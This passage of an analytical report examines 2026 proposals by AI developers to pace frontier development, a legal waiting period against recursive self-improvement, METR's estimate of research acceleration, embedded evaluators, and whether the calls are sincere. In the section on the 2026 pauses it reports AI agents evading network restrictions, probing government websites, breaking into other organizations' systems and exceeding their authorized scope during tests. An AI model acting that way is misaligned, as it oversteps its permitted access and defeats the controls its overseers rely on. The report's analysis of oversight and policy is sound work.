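| Hassabis | Yes, as a direction | No commitment | Left open with the other details |

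The four men therefore agreed on much less than headlines about a united call for a slowdown implied. Two promised to allow outside observers, but none promised in these statements to delay training or releasing a particular model. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thought the plan was unlikely to happen because Washington had rejected a slowdown and Chinese state media had attacked the proposal.

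### From an essay to a law

By late November Amodei had concluded that voluntary steps would not be enough. In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined American legislation with at least five elements:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, and independent auditors would check the assessments.
- They would have to test their models and submit to audits.
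- They would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- Speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
- The law would provide for pacing the frontier of AI.

The first three would give outsiders information about a developer's work, and only the last two deal directly with speed. Anthropic had taken voluntary steps toward the framework, including its own 14-day waiting period.

Amodei also took positions on preemption and liability, two legal questions that would affect how much such a law achieved. Preemption allows a federal law to prevent states from making their own rules on the same subject. Amodei wrote that a federal bill should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling", as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, so most stricter state laws could stand. Under his proposal, a developer that obeyed the new law would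 still have to pay for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz, who criticized much else, strongly agreed with him on both points. A company that wanted federal regulation mainly to protect itself would have asked for a law that overrode stricter state rules and limited its liability.

### The waiting period

The most specific proposal in Part 2 is a legal limit on how soon a new model may help to build the next one. Amodei describes recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a matter of degree. At one end, Anthropic has for years used models to speed up the mathematics on its chips and to write code that filters training data. At the other, which Amodei calls "full RSI", a model would build its successor, which would build another, with no human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI is not yet capable of full RSI but may be soon, and that no company should do it.

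To set a legal line between these extremes, he proposes that for an initial 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Because the rule depends on how new the model is and on the purpose of the work, officials would not have to judge how much of a research project a machine had done. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) relays his comparison of the rule to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running out of control. The wait would also give people time to study a model before developers use it to improve its successor.

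A simple calculation shows how much delay this would cause. Suppose a developer needs 180 days to produce a new generation of model with help from its older models, but would need only 90 with help from the newest. Suppose also that progress is even, the developer obeys the rule, and staff keep working at the slower rate during the wait.

With no wait, a new generation arrives every 90 days. With a 14-day wait, the developer does 14/180 of the work, about 8%, before it may use the new model. The remaining 92% goes twice as fast and takes 83 days, for a total of 97. With a 60-day wait, the developer does a third of the work at the slower rate and the rest in another 60 days, which makes 120. A 90-day wait covers half of the work, the other half takes 45 days, and the interval is 135 days. For a wait of W days, up to 180, the formula is:

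interval = 90 + W/2

Each day of waiting adds only half a day to the interval, because work continues at half the speed. The table compares this case with two others. In one, all work on the next model stops during the wait. In the other, work continues, but the newest model makes research ten times as fast, so a generation would take 18 days without any rule.

| Waiting period | Days between generations: help doubles the speed | Help doubles the speed, but all work stops during the wait | Help makes work ten times as fast |
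|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 90 | 90 | 18 |
| 14 days | 97 | 104 | 31 |
| 60 days | 120 | 150 | 72 |
| 90 days | 135 | 180 | 99 |

Under the main assumptions, even the 90-day wait would not restore the original six-month interval unless the developer stopped all work on the next model, which the proposal does not require. A 14-day wait would lengthen the interval by about 8%, a difference that an ordinary technical problem could easily hide.

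The wait makes a bigger difference if AI help becomes very strong. In the last column, generations would come 18 days apart, or about 20 a year, and a 90-day wait would reduce that to fewer than four. However useful the newest model became, the interval could never be shorter than the wait. This fits the comparison with a control rod, because the rule would slow ordinary progress moderately and is mainly meant to prevent a runaway acceleration. A 14-day wait, though, would still allow up to 26 generations a year.

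The calculation probably overstates the effect because it assumes that older models give only the slower rate of progress. In a fast series, the previous model would have finished its own wait and might be nearly as useful as the new one, so the developer would lose very little time. The effect also depends heavily on what counts as "significantly greater capabilities". If the law set a high threshold, a developer might improve its models in many small steps without starting a new waiting period.

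A wait required by law would at least bind competitors equally. Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the main example, a company that adopted a 90-day wait alone would lose 45 days to its rivals with each model generation, so its lead could be gone after two or three generations.

### Are the proposals too weak?

After the September essay, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thought that Amodei wanted to slow to about 50, and that the only safe choice was to stop. After reading about the 14-day rule in Part 2, he decided that 85 was a fairer figure than 50 (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

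Häggström supposed that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. If no progress happened during the waits, the rule would gain 6 × 14 = 84 days, less than three months. He called both assumptions optimistic. If work continued at half speed during the waits, as in the example above, the rule would gain 42 days.

Häggström acknowledged that Amodei also wanted the law to require a longer wait, which by the same calculation would gain much more time. Six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 360 to 540 days, within or very close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei asked for in September. If work continued at half speed, the gain would be 180 to 270 days, well short of that target unless the agency extended the wait. The criticism is therefore very strong against Anthropic's voluntary rule but weaker against the legislation. Häggström's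 remaining objection is moral. He believes that a company on course to destroy the world should delay doing so whatever its competitors do.

Mowshowitz was more concerned about enforcement. He supported audited risk reports but doubted that anyone could write the requirement in a way that would be hard for a determined company to evade. He noted that Anthropic already has one safety framework for complying with SB 53, a California law, alongside its own Responsible Scaling Policy. The major developers already test their models before release, so a duty to test changes little unless a bad result has consequences. He welcomed embedded evaluators but thought that developers were not giving them the full access that the term "employee-like" had suggested, partly because the companies had trade secrets to protect.

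Other critics thought the law would give the state too much power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei had written pages about making AI trustworthy and nothing about the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. He also expected that rules suited to companies with large legal teams would let established developers shut out newcomers. Mowshowitz, by contrast, feared that the rules would have no force. Amodei's qualified agency could disappoint both men if it had wide powers and poor technical judgement.

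Amodei replied to those who want a complete stop that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits of AI are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

Mowshowitz pointed out that Amodei's first reason applies only to a pause that leaves China out. He wanted Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If Amodei would still refuse, the dispute is about his third reason. Mowshowitz could find no explanation of why Amodei believed that Anthropic could build AI safely or would notice in time if it could not.

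China also makes it harder to slow AI development. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In September, he hoped for a slowdown of a year or two. If only American developers slowed down by that much, they could lose their whole lead, so his plan needs export controls that hold China back, an agreement that slows China too, or a smaller slowdown than he asked for.

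### OpenAI's alternative

In OpenAI's proposal of 30 November, Altman and Brockman called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. They also wanted developers to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

The second principle is close to Amodei's checkpoints, but the first goes further than anything in his case for more time. Amodei wants to slow down so that alignment research can catch up, and if it did, much of the reason to wait would be gone. Altman and Brockman would limit even perfectly aligned AI, because people might not be able to control something vastly beyond their understanding. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman conceded that this was a high-level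 idea and "not a natural position" for him.

OpenAI would measure capability using perplexity, for which lower scores are better, and other evaluations. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for the latest models. It also notes that Pachocki's essay of a week earlier had not named a first threshold. As he had proposed, the test for going past that threshold would be how well people can monitor a model, and monitoring had become harder as models grew more capable.

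Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between developers and does not reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's scores, because they come from the company's internal code. A limit on perplexity alone would miss much the same gains as a limit on pretraining, and OpenAI did not specify the "other evaluations" that would have to detect those gains.

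The proposal also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. OpenAI wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment. This commitment is conditional, like Amodei's promise to stop if Anthropic could not build AI safely, and OpenAI did not say who would judge whether the condition had been met.

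## Did the developers slow down?

OpenAI and Anthropic both postponed some training and releases in 2026, which slowed development in those cases. Overall, though, development sped up, at least at Anthropic, where METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the pace had roughly doubled. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released new models in the ten weeks after Amodei's September essay.

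### The pauses and delays of 2026

The table lists the steps the two companies took voluntarily. It leaves out the models that the US government made Anthropic suspend and OpenAI delay in the summer.

| When | What stopped | What continued | How long | Stated reason | Who outside could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic: public release of Mythos | From April, use by about forty companies | About four months | Mythos could find and exploit software flaws | Customers could see that it was not on sale, but not when it was ready |
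| August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Other kinds of training; sale of existing models | Two weeks | Safety work after the Hugging Face attack | Nobody without access to the training schedule |
| August | OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Sale of existing models | Until 28 August | Safety work after the Hugging Face attack | Nobody without access to the training schedule |
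| August | Anthropic: higher-risk training environments and outside cybersecurity tests | Other training; sale of existing models | Several weeks | Claude's unauthorized actions during tests | The testing firms, for their own tests only |
| September | OpenAI: training, testing and tool-using operation of its most capable models | Sale of released models | End date unclear | Agents had evaded limits on their internet access | Nobody without access to the company's systems |
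| October | OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sale of GPT-6 Astra | Open-ended | The model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope | Customers can see whether it is on sale, but not the test results |
| November to January | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | Smaller experiments; sale of current models | At least six weeks | Security of the weights; alignment | Evaluators who can see internal plans |
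| By 30 November | Anthropic: general release of new frontier models, and full internal use of one model | Sale of existing models | Release: until it detects misuse better. Internal use: not stated | Safety and security | Customers, for the release; evaluators, for the internal use |
| From 30 November | Anthropic: use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | Safety and security research with the new model | 14 days per model | To slow recursive self-improvement | Evaluators, if Anthropic shows them records of use |

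The August pauses followed misbehaviour by the companies' own AI agents. OpenAI described its two-week halt and the longer hold on its largest run in *Path to Astra* (2026). At Anthropic, Claude models had broken into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic's product teams stopped developing new features and that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI installed monitoring that alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, with an automatic pause if they cannot resolve the alert in that time.

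These were pauses for repairs, and training could resume once the companies considered the repairs finished. Axios noted that neither company was stopping.

OpenAI's September pause was broader. The Press Trust of India attributed it to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Outsiders cannot check that condition, so it is unclear when the pause ended or whether all of it has ended. Some training had probably resumed by mid-November, because OpenAI then described outside assessments of models "during training and internal use" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

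Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. OpenAI could still use the model internally, so shelving the release may have affected customers more than the pace of development.

Anthropic's longest delay came before Amodei called for pacing. Tech Trenches reports that he wrote in October that the company had held its Mythos model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". When Anthropic announced the model in April, it gave access to about forty companies. An unauthorized group got in the same day through a contractor's access, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

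The postponed pretraining run is the best documented of Anthropic's later steps. Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders can verify the delay but acknowledges that Anthropic disclosed it in the prospectus for its stock market listing on 26 October, five weeks before Amodei's second essay. Anthropic said in the prospectus that it had decided to postpone pretraining a new base model "for more than a month". A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Anthropic very probably did delay something. But the reason it gave there was to protect the weights from theft, and Amodei added alignment in the essay. He said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to The Straits Times.

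The delay does not affect the models customers can already use, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Anthropic used the time to set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects, mainly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. These transfers could slow capability research for longer than six weeks if the employees stay in their new jobs. The size of the slowdown depends on how many people remain on the old teams and how much of their work Claude can take over.

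The 14-day rule is the hardest step to check. Anthropic applies it to any new model that advances the frontier, and Amodei calls it an experiment. Tech Trenches notes that he did not say whether anyone would record which jobs used a new model during the two weeks, or publish those records.

### New models, training runs and data centres

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay, and OpenAI presented GPT-6 Sol minutes later, according to Freedom Bunker. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, then its most powerful models, though it limited Mythos to vetted organizations. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing."

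Given the November releases, Anthropic's hold on general release can also have had only a limited effect by the time Amodei announced it. On 30 November, the hold either was less than three weeks old or covered only models more powerful than Fable 5.2. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei called the delays in launching models, both internally and to customers, "costly".

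A release is weak evidence about the pace of training, because the developer may have trained the model months earlier. METR's report on three unreleased Anthropic models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, contains better evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* relays that their training runs ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October. So Anthropic kept finishing new models during the weeks when it paused some training environments and Amodei called for a slower pace.

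Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital expenditure of about $725 billion for 2026, up 77% from 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. They made these plans before September, so the total doesn't reflect how they responded to Amodei. But none of the steps in the table limits chip purchases or data centre construction, so computing power keeps growing during the delays.

### How fast did capabilities grow?

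METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is the most detailed outside measurement of a developer's pace. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

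The main calculation uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models had risen before and after October 2025. The scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier rate. METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

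The result depends on which models the calculation includes and which method it uses. Bot Mutiny reports that alternative methods gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because the scores of Anthropic's older models were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to the tests than those of its rivals.

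The estimate rose after METR added data from newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, compares METR's 1.9 with the earlier figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model. He writes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Tests of public models can therefore miss a speed-up inside a company, and they could miss a slowdown for the same reason.

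METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI help accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. This partly answers the doubt about Anthropic's spending that Hyperdimensional relayed, because computing power that grows at a constant rate can explain steady progress but not an acceleration. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

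In informal polls, employees using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered these answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because a whole company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do. METR also warned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement, since it measures tasks whose results are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period.

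Readers cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable concern for a company that wants the industry to slow down, but the information is also commercially valuable to Anthropic.

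The public version of Anthropic's August risk report, which was less clear than the private one, said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

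The difference matters because a doubling is close to the level at which Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy recommends much stronger protections for the whole industry. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research.

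METR's figures mostly describe the year before the September essay, so they cannot show whether the essay changed anything, but they are useful for judging the size of Anthropic's later delay. Suppose Anthropic makes as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. Stopping all capability work for six weeks would leave 46 weeks, enough for about 1.8 years of progress at the earlier rate. The actual effect should be smaller, because Anthropic delayed only one pretraining run and continued smaller experiments.

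The wider evidence does not show a slowdown either. In late November, METR evaluated publicly available models and found that their AI research skills were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). GPT-6 Astra scored 167 on Epoch AI's index in September 2026, compared with 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

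Epoch's index is useful for measuring progress over a year or more, but not over a few months. At 14 points a year, the best score would rise by about three points between 12 September and the beginning of December. If developers had halved their pace, it would rise by about one and a half points less. A single release can easily make that much difference, because the best score changes only when a stronger model appears. The index also covers only models that Epoch can test, so a developer that trains at full speed but delays its releases may appear to have slowed down.

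### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic began to carry out its promise of embedded evaluators within a week of making it. On 18 September it announced a partnership with the consulting company Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the partnership over five years. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

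On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that the team had six people. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three levels, and only METR was at the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

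METR's new terms are better than those for its report on the speed-up, which McCandlish described as a separate project. For that report, Anthropic could remove anything that was not public. Under the new embedded terms, it may remove only a few kinds of information, and METR may say publicly what kind of material is missing and whether it agrees with the removal. Anthropic may still remove details of model architecture, which could include some of the evidence about why models are improving.

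OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is much narrower, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says it is "not comparable" to an employee's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Began by mid-October | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
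| Access | Tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training records and employees | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and their records |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic may remove customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture | OpenAI may ask for the removal of confidential information, including evidence | OpenAI may ask for the removal of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |

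Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will examine whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, but mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work.

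These projects could reveal serious safety problems. They are less suited to checking whether OpenAI has slowed down, because none of the four is about the general pace of the company's research. Transluce could not state in its report how good an unreleased model was, even if its staff had tested one.

Critics focused on Altman's September promise of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, called the September promise "an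 awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to talk to more employees and that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time.

Even the arrangement at Anthropic is small for the job. Six people who read internal documents and also design their own tests will have to leave much unexamined. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, noted that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure.

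### Which facts would show a slowdown?

Outsiders can see when a developer releases each model and how well it performs. Longer gaps between releases and smaller gains across all the leading developers for a year or more would be good evidence of a slowdown. One late model would be much weaker evidence, because technical trouble or a shortage of chips can also cause a delay. Outsiders can also follow data-centre construction, chip purchases and capital expenditure. A fall in these would point to slower growth in computing power, though not necessarily to a deliberate choice. As a listed company, Anthropic now has to report to investors, who can compare its spending with its statements about pacing.

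Only the companies can see the most direct evidence, which includes the originally planned and actual dates of a training run, the computing power it used, the scores of unreleased models and how much research a new model did in its first two weeks.

Embedded evaluators could check much of this if their terms allowed it. METR has already seen many of the relevant figures at Anthropic, including scores for unreleased models and the computing power used in training, and its October estimate provides a baseline. If METR repeated the measurement in 2027 and found that Anthropic's pace had fallen well below twice the earlier rate, with no shortage of chips or ideas to explain it, that would be strong evidence that the company had deliberately slowed down. Evaluators would need the same figures from OpenAI, Google and the other leading developers to tell whether the whole frontier had slowed.

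## Are the calls sincere, or do they serve the callers?

Critics who accept that Anthropic and OpenAI postponed some work still dispute why the companies' leaders want a wider slowdown. Outsiders cannot observe what Amodei or Altman believes, but they can compare what the two men said and did with what a purely self-interested executive would have said and done.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

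Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. A costly signal is an act that someone insincere would avoid because they would lose too much by it. An essay about the dangers of AI is close to cheap talk, because an executive could write one out of either real concern or self-interest.

An act is a costly signal only if it costs more than an insincere person would gain from it. Suppose a reputation for caution would bring a developer $2 billion in extra sales and easier recruitment. A delay that costs $1 billion would then be profitable even for a developer that cares nothing about safety. A delay that costs $5 billion would make sense only for a developer that values the added safety at more than $3 billion.

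Conditional commitments are weak evidence of sincerity for the same reason. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it expected to slow down if its rivals verifiably did so too, but it would not have to give up anything until they agreed.

Critics and defenders have offered four main explanations of the calls, and each predicts different behaviour.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
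|---|---|---|
| Rules would keep competitors out | Calls for rules that cost newcomers and makers of free models the most | Support for rules that slow the leaders most |
| Warnings advertise the product or the shares | Warnings that stress the product's power and are loudest before a sale | Similar warnings when the speaker had nothing to sell |
| A trailing company wants the leader stopped | Calls from companies that are behind, which fade when they catch up | Calls from companies in front |
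| The callers believe what they say | Sacrifices larger than the benefit of being believed | Promises dropped once they become expensive |

### Would the rules keep competitors out?

A hypothetical cost illustrates Le Pogam's complaint that only companies with many lawyers could cope with the rules. If audits and embedded evaluators cost every developer $20 million a year, Anthropic, which had revenue of $35 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue on them. A start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend 20%.

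Anthropic would also profit from hindering its competitors. Its cheapest rivals offer open models, which anyone can download and run. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models trail closed ones by only about four months. The Chinese company Moonshot charges half as much for its Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5. On the developer platform Vercel, open models handled more than half of the text traffic in August, up from 13% in April, although Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. The commentator Ed Dowd, quoted by Freedom Bunker, called the campaign for pacing "House Monopoly", because open-source rivals would have to meet the common standards.

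Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told the developers to police themselves without forming a cartel. Companies that agree to improve their products more slowly can spend less on training and may face less pressure to cut prices. Amodei wrote in September that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Executives would prefer a slowdown that includes their rivals whether they were sincere or wanted a cartel, so that preference does not reveal their motive.

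The details of Amodei's proposals are more informative. Tighter controls on chip exports and action against unauthorized distillation fit this explanation well because they would hurt the Chinese companies that undercut Anthropic's prices. But the waiting period fits poorly. It would start only when a developer finished a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, so a company four months behind might never have to wait and could catch up while the leader waited. The law would not apply to Chinese developers at all. Amodei's positions on state laws and liability also count against this explanation.

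### Are the warnings advertising?

A developer that warns of its product's dangers also tells customers and investors how powerful the product is. The timing of Anthropic's calls adds to the suspicion that they serve the company. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus for a share sale, and three days later it published its essay, in which it asked for an option to slow down. Amodei's September essay appeared just under ten weeks before the company's shares began trading.

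The founders had a direct interest in the price. All seven were among the sellers in the offering, according to Vedomosti's *Anthropic идет на биржу* (2026), and each owned between 232 million and 245 million shares. At the offer price of $83, each stake was worth about $19 billion to $20 billion. The founders have committed to donate 80% of their wealth, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). If they keep that promise, each would still have about $4 billion from these shares. The promise makes greed a less convincing motive, but it does not rule out a desire for influence or for the company to win.

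It is doubtful that the warnings helped sell the shares. In *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research said investors should ask what "model misbehavior" meant for Anthropic's ability to grow. The company's expected valuation fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion in late October. Yeni Şafak attributes the fall to slower revenue growth and competition from cheaper models. The fall therefore does not prove that the essay backfired, but there is also no sign in these figures that it worked as advertising.

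Amodei also kept warning after the founders had sold some of their shares, publishing his second essay eleven days after the listing. The founders still had a reason to care about the share price. It rose 8% to $99 on the day of the essay, according to a Financial Times figure relayed by HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026). If the delay he announced that day caused the rise, it cost shareholders nothing and would be a poor signal of sincerity. However, the rise may have had other causes.

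A share sale explains OpenAI's calls less easily, because OpenAI was postponing its own listing in the same months. Advertising is also a poor explanation for Amodei's earliest work on AI's risks, since he was involved in that research by 2016, years before Anthropic existed.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic publicly filed its S-1 prospectus on 26 October 2026. It warned investors that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" relative to less cautious rivals, Yeni Şafak reported. It also disclosed the postponed pretraining run, saying the delay was needed to protect its weights from theft. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* adds that the company warned such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

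These statements deserve more weight than an essay because investors can sue over them more easily. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can claim damages if the registration statement was false on an important point or misleading because it left out a fact. They do not have to prove that the company lied on purpose, whereas someone who sued over an essay would usually have to prove that the author knew it was false or was reckless about the truth. The directors and the banks that sell the shares can be liable too, unless they show that they investigated with reasonable care.

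The prospectus is therefore evidence against a popular accusation, made by a social-media user quoted by Freedom Bunker, that Anthropic simply missed its schedule and then "rebrands the delay as heroic moral restraint". If a technical problem had been the real cause, the security explanation would have misled investors, and Anthropic would have taken a serious legal risk for a small gain in reputation. Security was probably at least one real reason. But the weights are Anthropic's most valuable property, so a company with no interest in public safety could have made the same choice to protect them. Only the alignment work, which Amodei added to the explanation five weeks later, is harder to explain by self-interest alone.

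Warnings about the future are weaker evidence than statements about past events. They are hard to prove false, and companies have a legal reason to list every danger they can think of, since shareholders who were warned have weaker grounds to sue. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Anthropic's was still unusually long, filling 93 of the filing's 335 pages (28%). The list from SpaceX, the rocket and AI company that owns xAI, filled 38 of about 277 pages (14%).

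Other passages are hard to reconcile with a slowdown. In the draft that Reuters saw in September, Anthropic wrote that new models drive its revenue and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases was "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) also reports that the company described the returns on its safety spending as unclear, and that safety work received about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July. That percentage leaves out safety work that needs little computing power, but it is small for a company whose leader thinks safety is falling behind.

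Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found the final version even less encouraging. In his reading, Anthropic's central business plan is to automate its own AI research, and it told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do so. He also thought that the company played down the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety, and that embedded evaluators were the only step it would take alone to pace itself. Five weeks later, Amodei asked Congress to limit the speed of that automation. The two positions are compatible if he wants every developer to slow down but does not want Anthropic to lose if the others don't. They also suggest that Anthropic will make small sacrifices alone but will make large ones only if its rivals do too.

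### What its corporate form allows

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. In an ordinary company, directors who put the public ahead of shareholders risk breaching their duties. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. He said that even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to run the site, they would have had to accept his offer because it was so far above their advisers' valuation of the company.

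Directors of a public benefit corporation have to balance three things: shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The company warned investors that this could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities even when that hurt the value of their shares in the near term, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

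The directors may therefore slow development, but this corporate form does not require it. The stated purpose is so broad that a director could cite it to justify postponing a model or releasing one that might help cure a disease. Delaware law also lets only shareholders, not the public, sue to enforce the directors' balancing duty. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the real test would come when public benefit "becomes costly".

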